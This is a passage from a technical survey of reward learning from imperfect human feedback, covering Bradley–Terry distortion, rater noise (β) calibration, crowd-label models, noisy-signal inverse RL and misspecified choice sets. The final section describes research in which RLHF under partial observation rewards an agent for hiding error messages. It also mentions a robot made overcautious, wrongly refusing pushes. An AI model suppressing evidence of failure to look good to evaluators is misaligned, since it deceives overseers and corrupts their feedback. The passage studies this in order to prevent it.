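Training with the Bradley–Terry loss can distort a model's probabilities even when every label is correct. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a language model that predicts what will happen when a robot pushes a cube. For each comparison, a judge picks whichever of two candidate outcomes is closer to what actually happened. Training then uses the Bradley–Terry formula, under which outcome i should beat outcome j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the model's probabilities for the two outcomes.

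In a simplified case, a cube ends up on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the other half, but never in the middle. When the judge compares "left" with "middle", "left" wins if the cube went left, and "middle" wins if it went right, because the middle is then closer to the truth. The other pairs also split evenly, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives each outcome a probability of one third. The middle never occurs, but it wins often because it is never far wrong, and fitting the loss converts those wins into probability.

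In the full experiment, the cube had to pass a protected object on its way to a goal, and each push could end in one of 12 ways. The researchers calculated the true probability of each outcome by simulating all 80 combinations of friction, control delay and position error. The initial model was already accurate, and its estimates of the probability of a hazard on new layouts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Before the feedback, it put 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that none of the 80 simulations produced. After 64 truthful comparisons per situation, that share rose to 39.0% in one run and 43.1% in another.

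More comparisons did not reduce the shift. The researchers calculated before training that the loss's optimum put 37.9% of the probability on such outcomes, and training on larger datasets ended near that figure. When they replaced the loss with the likelihood of the judge's actual rule, the same comparisons left only about 0.5% of the probability on those outcomes. In the simplified case, this likelihood would take into account that "left" and "right" never tie, although they would if the cube ever stopped in the middle.

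The Bradley–Terry model's predictions also became much more spread out, with an average entropy of about 1.4 nats compared with a true value of 0.53. This extra uncertainty made the robot too cautious, so with a fixed limit on acceptable risk, it wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Raising the limit removed most of the loss from these bad decisions, but choosing the new limit required the true probabilities, which the comparisons were meant to replace. The loss also depended on which outcomes received the misplaced probability. When the researchers excluded four physically impossible outcomes, all of them hazards, the shift in probability was still about 29 percentage points, but the average loss was too small to establish reliably.

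This result comes from one simulated task with one model and one judge, and a finer set of simulations reduced the misplaced probability by about an eighth. The cause is general, however, because the optimum depends on the judge's rule, the true probabilities and the choice of candidates, not on the language model. The loss equals DPO's with τ = 1 and a reference policy that gives every outcome equal probability. Shi and colleagues did not test other values of τ or a trained reference policy, so the size of the effect in ordinary DPO is unknown.

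## How much noise to assume, and for whom

A learner that uses the noisy-rational model needs a value for β, and many researchers leave it at 1 for everyone. The learner then treats mistakes as strong evidence if a person's true β is below 1, and discounts good evidence if it is above 1.

### Why choices do not reveal β

In the noisy-rational model, β appears only as a multiplier of the reward. Options worth 1, 0.5 and 0 have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when β = 2, and so do options worth 2, 1 and 0 when β = 1. More choice data improves the estimate of β times the reward, but we still can't tell whether someone cares mildly and chooses carefully or cares strongly and chooses carelessly.

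Even the sign of β is ambiguous, because reversing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets reliability vary with the context and interprets a negative value as indicating a non-expert or adversarial teacher, but the same choices would also fit a reliable teacher with the opposite preferences.

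The assumed noise level matters when the learner weighs the learned reward against something with its own scale, such as a KL penalty, a prior over rewards or another person's feedback. It doesn't matter if the learner only maximises that reward, since rescaling by a positive number doesn't change which option is best.

Additional information can separate the two factors. Kaufmann and colleagues point to a calibration reward, a task where the value of each option is already known. If someone knows that two options are worth 1 and 0 and picks the better one 88% of the time, their β is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Researchers can also fix the scale by convention, such as by setting the gap between the best and worst options to 1, but then a careful person who is nearly indifferent between the options gets a low β.

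If several people share one reward, their choices reveal how reliable they are relative to one another. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) has each teacher compare the same two items repeatedly. If a teacher picks the worse item with probability P, the estimate is

β = ln(1/P − 1)

in units set by the unknown reward gap. Teachers who err 12% and 27% of the time get about 2 and 1, so the first is twice as reliable, whatever the gap is. The same reasoning works for one person who gives two types of feedback about the same reward. In simulations with two teachers whose true values were 1 and 0.01, the mean squared error was 0.061 after rescaling the larger estimate to 1. The paper calls this accurate, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which could make a useless teacher look moderately informative. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes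 that the learner already knows each teacher's β and uses the values to decide whom to ask.

### Calibrating β with a known reward

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether measuring β is worth the trouble. They give a person a known reward r′, ask for feedback as if the person wanted that reward, and choose the β that maximises the total over all the feedback of

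β r′(c) − ln Σ exp(β r′(c′))

where c is the person's choice and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. At the maximum, the model's average reward equals the average reward of the person's choices. This is Jaynes's constraint again, except that here the learner can measure the average because it knows the rewards.

The simulations used a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner and a small amount of randomness in each move. Each reward function assigned one number to each colour, and the squares of the four numbers added up to 1 to fix the scale. The learner considered 1,000 candidate reward functions. It received 20 pieces of calibration feedback, five for each of four known reward functions, and then five pieces about the unknown one. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops.

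Ghosal and colleagues compared learners that assumed the default β = 1, used the fitted value, or knew the true value. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best behaviour possible under the true reward and 1 is no better than random. When the simulated person was very noisy, using the fitted value led to much lower regret than using the default, and about the same regret as knowing the true value. When the person was more reliable than the default assumed, using the default did little harm to behaviour but made the reward estimates less accurate.

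### Why it is safer to guess low

The researchers conclude that a learner unsure of β should err on the low side, and they give three propositions in support:

- If a person makes a suboptimal choice, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β × g), where β is the assumed value and g is how far the choice fell short of the best option. This bound shrinks exponentially as β rises.
- The learner becomes more confident as β rises. At β = 0 it ignores the feedback, and as β grows without limit it rules out every reward under which the choice was a mistake.
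- If the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes, so a low value costs nothing.

The last proposition is too strong because its proof leaves out the denominator of the noisy-rational formula. Suppose two colours are worth 0.8 and 0.6, and the person correctly picks the first. With β = 1, this choice has a probability of 0.55 under the true reward but 0.80 under rewards of 0.71 and −0.71, which also satisfy the scale rule. The likelihood therefore favours an exaggerated gap. Both rewards rank the same colour first, which may be why low values of β distorted the estimates in the simulations without harming behaviour much.

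A small Bayesian update shows the other two propositions. Suppose the first option is worth 1 and the second is worth 0, and a learner assigns a probability of 0.9 to these values and 0.1 to the reverse.

| Assumed β | Belief in the truth after a wrong choice | Belief in the truth after a right choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.999 |

Assuming β = 5 gains almost nothing when the person is right, but it lets a single mistake overturn a well-founded belief. A person whose true β is 1 makes such mistakes 27% of the time.

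*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for a newer Bayesian method. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality generally worked better than overestimating it. The effect depended on the amount of data, and deliberately underestimating rationality gave the best results when there were few demonstrations.

### Treating bias as noise

A fitted β can also help when people's errors follow a pattern. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases in demonstrations. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, people with an extremal bias focused on the most intense moments, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes (pessimists did the opposite). Each simulated person was noisy-rational with β = 1 under their own distorted view of the task.

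Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and the extremal bias. It made no difference for optimism, and regret grew as that bias became stronger. When a person was both myopic and extremal, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. Fitting β helped when the feedback was myopic comparisons, but not significantly when it was myopic emergency stops.

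Part of the explanation is whether β carries over from the calibration reward to the unknown one. The best-fitting β was nearly the same for every reward function under myopia but varied under optimism. Strong optimism also produced behaviour that no combination of β and reward could reproduce well. Even with a stable β and a close fit, the model did worse under extreme myopia than the learner with the correct bias built in, because nearly every candidate reward explained the behaviour equally well. A low β makes the learner rely less on biased feedback, but it can't recover information that the bias has removed.

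### Which kind of feedback to ask for

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only when people were fairly reliable. At low values of β, comparisons were more informative, even if the person was equally rational in giving both kinds of feedback.

For example, suppose a learner has four equally likely hypotheses about the reward of 24 options. Twenty options are worth 0 under all of them. The other four form two opposed pairs. Under each hypothesis, a different one of these four is worth 1, its opposite is worth −1, and the other pair is worth 0. The table gives the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty, in nats.

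| β | One demonstration | The best single comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.65 |

A noisy demonstrator usually picks one of the twenty uninformative options, whereas a comparison can leave them out. A reliable demonstrator picks the best of the 24, which reveals more than any answer to a comparison of two. The common rule of thumb of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons would therefore be the wrong order for a noisy person.

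An incorrect β can lead the learner to ask the wrong question as well as misinterpret the answer. In one simulation, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. The default of 1 made comparisons look much less useful than they were, so using the correct values to select questions mattered a great deal. The advice to guess a low β applies to interpreting feedback, and can lead to worse choices when the learner is deciding what to ask.

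Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people on the same kind of grid. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The grid advanced six steps a second, and the agent kept sliding if the person didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each trajectory spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested the learner on the fifth.

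Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped most when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not independent. The study used an interface built to make the two types of feedback differ in difficulty, so it does not show how much they usually differ.

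A more basic limitation is that calibration requires people to act on preferences that aren't their own. They can do this with coloured tiles when a chart lists each tile's value. An annotator judging essays has no such chart, and is unreliable partly because they don't know what they think. Calibrating on a task with stated values would therefore probably overestimate their β, which is more harmful than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may be difficult outside settings such as driving simulators, and leave methods that don't need it to future work.

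### Separate reliability for each question and each rater

A single β for each type of feedback still treats all questions as equally hard. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the annotator's answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then

β = σ(k(c − D))

where c is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and c = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Since D describes the chosen response and not the question, an annotator who avoids a trap keeps almost full weight.

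In the experiments, where three out of four labels favoured the biased response, models trained with the adjusted β picked the unbiased response more often than models trained without it. However, the adjusted formula no longer describes how a person chooses, because the two responses' probabilities of winning can add up to more than 1. If the unbiased response is better by 2, its probability is σ(0.95 × 2), or 0.87, and the biased response's is σ(−0.05 × 2), or 0.48. The adjusted β is better understood as a weight that lets the language model's judgements override some of the annotators' labels. The result is only as good as those judgements, and the method needs examples with known answers to set k and c.

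Another approach estimates each rater's reliability from the comparisons themselves. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that rater r follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. If item i scores m points higher than item j, then

P(r prefers i to j) = qσ(m) + (1 − q)/2

This is the earlier label-flip model with a separate flip rate, (1 − q)/2, for each rater. Rescaling the rewards can offset a change in β but not a change in q, because q limits how often a rater is right even on the easiest pairs.

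The method alternates between two steps. It first uses the current scores to calculate the probability that each judgement was real rather than a coin flip. It then updates the scores and every rater's q, weighting each judgement by that probability. For a rater with q = 0.8, a judgement that the current scores make 90% likely gets a weight of 0.88, and one they make 10% likely gets 0.44. For a rater with q = 0.3, the weights are 0.44 and 0.08. The fit improves at every round, but the method may stop at a local optimum.

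Aczel and colleagues tested the method on people's rankings of 28 image-compression models, with an official leaderboard as the reference. They resampled the raters thousands of times and counted how often each method put the right model first.

| Raters | Bayesian Bradley–Terry | With rater quality |
|---|---|---|
| Screened for eyesight and display quality | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 61.4% |
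| All | 75.3% | 99.3% |

Modelling rater quality made little difference when the raters were uniformly good. Even with unscreened raters, it barely changed the overall ranking, whose correlation with the leaderboard rose from 0.837 to 0.843. The method can't tell raters apart unless there are several of them, each with several comparisons. Some unscreened raters disagreed with the final ranking more than half the time. Because the quality parameter q can't be negative, the model can give these raters' answers no weight, but it can't learn from them by reversing them. Two of the researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study.

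### Minimax entropy for crowd labels

Crowd workers often sort items into categories instead of comparing them, and some items are harder than others for everyone. *Learning from the Wisdom of Crowds by Minimax Entropy* (Zhou, Platt and colleagues, 2012) used maximum entropy to estimate the workers' skill, the items' difficulty and the true labels together.

Let zᵢⱼₖ be 1 if worker i gave item j the label k, and 0 otherwise. Let πᵢⱼₖ be the probability of that label, and let yⱼₗ be 1 if item j truly belongs to class l. The method solves

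min over y, max over π: −Σ πᵢⱼₖ ln πᵢⱼₖ

subject to

Σᵢ πᵢⱼₖ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼₖ for each item j and label k

Σⱼ yⱼₗ πᵢⱼₖ = Σⱼ yⱼₗ zᵢⱼₖ for each worker i, label k and true class l

The first constraint matches the number of votes for each label on each item. The second matches each worker's pattern of confusion, such as how often they call one breed of dog by another's name. For given true labels, the maximum-entropy solution for an item of class l is

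πᵢⱼₖ = exp(aᵢₖₗ + bⱼₖ) / Σₛ exp(aᵢₛₗ + bⱼₛ)

where the multipliers a describe the worker's expertise and the multipliers b describe how confusing the item is. Suppose there are two classes and a worker's expertise favours the right label by 2. On a neutral item they are right 88% of the time. On an item whose appearance favours the wrong label by 1.5, they are right only 62% of the time.

The outer minimisation then selects the true labels that make the workers' answers least random. Suppose that under one set of labels a worker named nine out of ten terriers correctly, and under another only five out of ten. Leaving item difficulty aside, the entropy per answer is 0.33 nats under the first set and 0.69 under the second, so the method selects the first. This is justified because minimising the fitted entropy also minimises the KL divergence from the workers' true answer probabilities to the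 fitted ones. That divergence equals the fitted entropy minus the true entropy, and only the fitted entropy depends on the labels y.

The proof assumes that the learner knows the true expected counts. In practice each item has only a few labels, so Zhou and colleagues let the counts deviate from the data and penalise large deviations. Minimising entropy favours consistent answers even when they are wrong. A worker who always swaps two breeds is as predictable as an expert, and the method can use their answers as long as others label correctly. Because the algorithm starts from the majority vote, it would probably adopt the swap if most workers made it.

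| Method | Dog breeds | Web search relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Average worker | 70.6% | 37.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.1% | 73.1% |
| Worker skill only (Dawid and Skene) | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Minimax entropy | 84.6% | 88.1% |

In the dog data, 52 workers gave 7,354 labels to 807 photographs of four breeds. The average worker labeled a Norfolk terrier as a Norwich terrier 27% of the time, but as either of the two large breeds less than 2% of the time, a difference that a single error rate would miss. Adding item difficulty to a model of worker skill corrected only about four more photographs, but about 108 more of the 2,665 search results that workers had rated from 1 to 5.

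In *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015) later added a term that gives probabilities for the true labels instead of a single answer, so that developers can send close calls to an expert. They also showed that only the exponential form makes a comparison of two items' difficulty independent of which worker labelled them. This is appealing in a measurement, but it means the model can't represent a specialist who finds the generally harder item easier. The method also assumes that every item has one true label, which may not hold for raters who want different things.

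### Demonstrators of unequal skill

Several researchers have extended maximum-entropy IRL to demonstrators of unequal skill by giving each a separate β and assuming they all share one reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can fail badly when the β values are fixed in advance, even if worse demonstrators get lower values.

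Their proof uses a choice between two actions, of which the first is better. One good demonstrator picks it nearly always, and several bad demonstrators always pick the second. Suppose the good one picks the first action 90% of the time and has a β of 5, while each bad one has a β of 0.5, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner then fits these gaps between the two actions:

| Number of bad demonstrators | Fitted reward of first action minus second |
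|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.00 |
| 20 | −0.60 |

With more than eight bad demonstrators, the learner prefers the wrong action. Any positive β, however small, implies that a person chooses the better action more often than not, so enough people who usually choose the worse one will outweigh the expert. A β of zero would remove their influence, and a negative β would describe them correctly.

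Kim and colleagues replace β with a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible average reward, and keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit. If the good demonstrator's limit is 0.1, the second action can't be better than the first by more than about 0.11, because the demonstrator, who chooses the first 90% of the time, would then fall short by more than 0.1. Adding bad demonstrators with loose limits doesn't change this. But someone has to supply correct limits, and the researchers acknowledge that these are often unknown.

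They compared the two approaches on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.39 to 0.04 with their method, but only from 0.56 to 0.55 with maximum entropy.

The maximum-entropy learner used β = 1 for every demonstrator, while the rewards for all 2,000 combinations of state and action had to add up to 1. The average reward was only 0.0005, and for rewards spread evenly over the grid, β = 1 describes nearly random behaviour. But the demonstrators were competent apart from the shortcuts they didn't know. The experiment therefore can't separate a weakness of maximum entropy from a poor choice of β for rewards of that scale.

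Estimating β from the demonstrations doesn't solve the two-action problem either. Suppose the learner fits a separate non-negative β to one good and one bad demonstrator. If it ranks the actions correctly, it gets the best fit by treating the bad demonstrator as random, for a total log-likelihood of −1.02 per pair of choices. Reversing the ranking raises the total to −0.69, because the learner can then treat the bad demonstrator as a perfect expert and the good one as random. The wrong reward fits better because the bad demonstrator is more consistent. A few calibration tasks with known rewards would expose the error, since the bad demonstrator would fail them.

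## When the learner misreads the feedback

A learner can draw the wrong conclusion from correct feedback if it mishears an instruction or loses sight of half a demonstration. In communication theory, what the person means is a message, what the learner receives is a signal, and the channel is the probability of each signal given each message. The flip-rate model of comparison labels is the smallest case, with two messages and two signals.

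A learner that has only the signals can't use ordinary maximum entropy, which requires the average of each feature over the messages.

### Choosing the likeliest meaning

Replacing each signal with its most likely meaning and then applying maximum entropy as usual is an obvious fix, but it can fail. *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (Bogert and Kothe, 2023) gives a small example with three messages and two signals. For instance, the messages could be "carry on", "stop" and "slow down", and a robot could hear either silence or a shout.

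| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of signal 1 (silence) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Chance of signal 2 (a shout) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The learner knows this table and has received enough signals to know that signal 2 arrives exactly 10% of the time. Its model's only feature is whether the message is message 1. Nothing in the model distinguishes message 2 from message 3, so maximum entropy makes them equally likely.

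These facts leave only one possible answer. The messages must produce signal 2 at the observed rate:

0.05p₁ + 0.45p₂ + 0.05p₃ = 0.10

The probabilities sum to one, so this reduces to 0.05 + 0.40p₂ = 0.10, and p₂ = 0.125. Message 3 has the same probability, which leaves 0.75 for message 1.

The likeliest-meaning method treats every signal 2 as message 2. If the learner has no prior view about the messages, signal 1 is a tie between messages 1 and 3. Breaking the tie in favor of message 1 produces frequencies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the maximum-entropy fit keeps the 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly. A learner that used the true probabilities as its prior would get the same result, because message 1 is still the best single guess for signal 1, even though about 21% of that signal's occurrences come from messages 2 and 3. More data can't help, since the signal frequencies in this example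 are already exact.

| Method | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Signal 2 rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest meaning, tie goes to message 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Likeliest meaning, tie goes to message 3 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Maximum entropy on the signals, then on the feature | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 16% |
| The consistent answer | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 10% |

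The third row comes from a more careful attempt. It first finds the most spread-out distribution that fits the signals (0.4375, 0.125 and 0.4375), then fits the model to that distribution's average feature. After the second step, the result no longer fits the signals.

### Latent and uncertain maximum entropy

Shaojun Wang and colleagues dealt with a simpler version of the problem in 2001. In their latent maximum entropy principle, the learner sees only part of each message, but sees that part without error, and fills in the rest using the model's own probabilities.

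A camera watching the commuter from the earlier example covers only the 10-minute route and records nine trips out of ten. On the tenth, the commuter took either the 15-minute or the 20-minute route. The latent method gives a weight of −0.46 per minute and a probability of 0.91 that the unseen trip took 15 minutes. If it really took 20 minutes, the right weight was −0.345, and the method has hidden the commuter's mistake by favoring the more sensible route.

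Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022), in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, extended the idea to signals that are noisy instead of missing. If P̃(y) is the observed frequency of signal y, and f(w) is a feature of message w, their constraint is

Σ P(w) f(w) = Σ P̃(y) Σ P(w|y) f(w)

where the inner sum on the right runs over the messages that might lie behind y. Bayes' rule gives P(w|y) from the channel and the model. The unknown model is therefore on both sides of the equation, and the usual Lagrange solution no longer works exactly. The researchers keep the exponential form as an approximation and find its weights by expectation-maximisation, which is a loop:

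1. Start with a model that gives every message some probability.
2. Use the model and the channel to work out the probability of each meaning for each signal, and average the features with those probabilities.
3. Fit an ordinary maximum-entropy model to the averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model stops changing.

If the three messages in the example start out equally likely, message 1 has a probability of 0.39 given signal 1 and 0.09 given signal 2. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.36, so the next model assigns the messages probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The probability of message 1 rises to 0.55 after ten rounds and 0.74 after fifty, approaching 0.75.

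The loop can succeed where the likeliest-meaning method fails because it doesn't assign each signal a single meaning. If the model is already correct and the signal frequencies are exact, averaging P(w|y) over the signals gives back P(w), and the constraint holds. The likeliest-meaning method guarantees this only in special cases. But the loop finds only a local maximum of the likelihood, so its answer can depend on where it starts.

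Bogert and Kothe's later version requires the model to reproduce the frequency of every signal and, if several models do, picks the one with the highest entropy. They solve this directly with a general-purpose optimiser. They wrongly assume that mixing two maximum-entropy models always gives another, and conclude from this that the answer is always unique. For example, one model of the commuter might put nearly all trips on the 10-minute route and another nearly all on the 20-minute route. An even mixture averages 15 minutes and almost never uses the middle route, whereas the maximum-entropy model with that average uses all three equally. An optimiser may therefore stop at an answer that isn't the best one.

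### Simulations and a robot that listens

Bogert, Gui and Doshi generated random problems with random channels and measured the KL divergence between the learned and true distributions, with 1,100 runs for each sample size. The uncertain maximum-entropy method kept improving as the sample size grew, until it matched a control that was given the exact signal frequencies. The method that used the most likely meaning of each signal levelled off at a larger error.

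They then simulated a radio tower tracking a fugitive who was heading for one of two safe houses. The map had 11 locations, and each move succeeded 90% of the time. The tower's readings became less accurate with distance, and a mountain range blocked many of them, so the tower often received nothing. The learner had to recover the fugitive's reward function using maximum causal entropy IRL.

Four methods learned from the tower's readings. The first took the most likely location each time, so it treated every missed signal as a visit to the wrong safe house. When noise was low, it didn't improve with more data. The second discarded the missed signals and did better, but soon stopped improving. The third, the latent method, filled in those gaps and did better still, though its error also levelled off at a fairly high value. Only the fourth, the uncertain method, learned accurately with both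 low and high noise. A missed signal is evidence that the fugitive is far away or behind the mountains, and the methods that discarded it lost that evidence. The comparison with the latent method is more informative than the one with the first method, which the researchers themselves describe as a deliberately weak baseline.

Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, had already tried a similar loop on physical robots. One robot patrolled a hallway while another hid in a room and tried to learn the patroller's route so it could reach a goal unseen. The hidden robot could use a range finder when the patroller was in view, but it usually had only a microphone. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so a change in loudness shows whether the patroller is approaching. The learner sampled possible trajectories because there were too many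 to sum over.

With 30 minutes for each attempt, the hidden robot succeeded in 7 out of 10 runs using expectation-maximisation, 4 out of 10 using the most likely trajectory, and 1 out of 10 when it set off at a random time. Chance could easily produce the gap between 7 and 4. The simulations are better evidence, and they showed that the advantage of expectation-maximisation grew with the noise. In all these experiments the demonstrator was a machine following a fixed policy, so they test how well the learner handles noisy perception, not human ambiguity.

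### The channel has to be right

The method takes the channel as given, and small errors in the assumed channel can change the estimates a lot. In the three-message example, if the learner assumes that messages 1 and 3 have an 8% chance of producing signal 2, instead of 5%, its estimate for message 1 rises from 0.75 to 0.89. If it assumes 2%, the estimate falls to 0.63. If it assumes more than 10%, no set of message probabilities fits the signals, so the learner can detect the error. It can't detect smaller errors from the signals, because many combinations of channel and message probabilities give signal 2 a 10% chance.

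Limited data has a similar effect. In a sample of 100 signals, the share of signal 2 could easily be 7% or 13%, which would give message 1 a probability of 0.90 or 0.60, respectively. In Bogert and Kothe's simulations with small samples, their method was no better than the two-step method in the third row of the table above.

Even with unlimited data, the signals may not determine the true distribution. When Bogert and Kothe tested random problems with ten messages, their method recovered it almost exactly in about 57% of runs, excluding cases where each signal revealed its message. Errors were larger when there were few kinds of signal or many features, because more models then fit the evidence. Adding a second channel reduced the errors sharply, which is a reason to have people express the same wish in two forms, such as a word and a gesture.

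Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a related result for learning from comparisons. Their learner never sees the true state of the world and has to infer it using a learned model. Their bound on the reward error includes a sampling term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and a model error term that more comparisons don't reduce. If the hidden state's dependence on its past fades quickly enough, the learner's errors about that state stay bounded over time.

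Estimating a channel requires collecting signals whose meaning is already known, for instance by asking people to say "stop" on cue. But people may speak differently when they mean it. Calibrating β on a reward that isn't the person's own has the same problem.

### The wrong choice set

A learner can receive a signal perfectly and still misjudge the situation that produced it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches their eye, and who doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

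If the person picks an option outside the choice set the learner assumed, the learner can detect the error and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues study the cases where the person's choice does not reveal the error. They classify these cases by how the person's actual choice set overlaps with the assumed one and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set.

The researchers generated 24 pairs of choice sets for each class, in four grid worlds with lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best demonstration available to them, without noise. Regret in the table is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the correct choice set, so negative regret means the error helped.

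| Class | Learner's choice set | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the person's | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | The person's and more | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlaps the person's | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | The person's and more | Learner's set only | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlaps the person's | Learner's set only | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class because the errors often left the best policy unchanged. B3's average was high because of a few very large regrets, the largest being 24.7. A1 and A3 tended to make the learner overconfident, while A2 and B2 tended to make it underconfident.

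A1 and A2 mirror each other because, if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain. Average regret is then zero, provided that each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. That condition is hard to defend outside a simulation, because learners probably include options the person overlooked more often than they leave out options the person considered.

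The worst cases in B3 arise when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the learner assumes. Suppose a commuter dislikes long journeys, knows only a 20-minute and a 25-minute route, and sensibly takes the 20-minute one. The learner considers two possible weights on journey time, −0.2 and +0.2 per minute. With the correct choice set, this trip favours dislike of long journeys by 2.7 to 1. If the learner believes the options were 10, 15 and 20 minutes, the same trip favours *liking* long journeys by 7.4 to 1, the opposite of what the commuter wants.

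Adding the 25-minute route to the learner's set turns this into a B2 error. The odds still favour the wrong answer, but only by 2.7 to 1, because the learner now takes into account that the commuter avoided a worse route. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large choice set. This looks sensible as protection against the B3 disasters, but the apparent benefit of A2 is far too small to distinguish from zero in 24 trials. A large set can also do harm. In a further experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The learner's set contained one extra route, which avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and this addition led to a regret of 0.67.

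### The wrong grounding

Freedman and colleagues used demonstrations, which stand for themselves. Words and pushes need a grounding, and the learner can get that wrong as well.

Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car on a 10-minute route says "take it easy", meaning that the car should brake more gently. The learner instead grounds the phrase in the 20-minute scenic route, and silence in the current plan. It again considers weights of −0.2 and +0.2 per minute, with β = 1. Someone who likes long trips would choose the scenic route over the current plan with probability 0.88, and someone who dislikes them would do so with probability 0.12. One remark therefore moves the learner from even odds to 7.4 to 1 that the passenger likes long trips. With the right grounding, speaking and staying silent both lead to a 10-minute trip, so the remark gives no evidence about whether the passenger likes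 long trips.

The car now takes the scenic route and still brakes hard, so the passenger repeats the request. After three requests, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favor of the wrong interpretation. The passenger's attempts to correct the error have strengthened it. Assuming a lower β would slow this down but not prevent it.

A learner that is unsure of the grounding should keep both meanings open. The passenger knows what they mean and only the learner is uncertain, so the learner should calculate the probability of the remarks under each meaning and average those probabilities, much as the expectation-maximisation loop does with unclear signals. The standard formula instead averages the rewards of the trajectories an option could stand for, as though the passenger were choosing a lottery between gentle braking and the scenic route. That suits a button with unpredictable effects. If the learner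 gives each meaning an even chance and assumes that the phrase means the same thing every time, three requests produce odds of 6.4 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 from averaging the rewards. Both results still favour the wrong conclusion, but they leave more room for later evidence to reverse it. Neither calculation helps if the list of meanings doesn't include gentle braking.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

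In RLHF, a person who rates an AI agent often sees only its final answer or a log, not everything it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that a learner that ignores this gap ends up rewarding whatever looks good to that person.

The evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what they observe, and compares expected rewards under that belief. This is the noisy-rational model with the evaluator's belief as the grounding. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so with unlimited data it learns how good each trajectory looks to the evaluator, and training then maximises this apparent quality.

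In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program, CUDA. We assume this second installation succeeds half the time. Stopping after the driver is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. A failed attempt that leaves an error in the log is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

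| Policy | True average reward | How it looks if the evaluator suspects hiding with probability 0.5 | With probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Install and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
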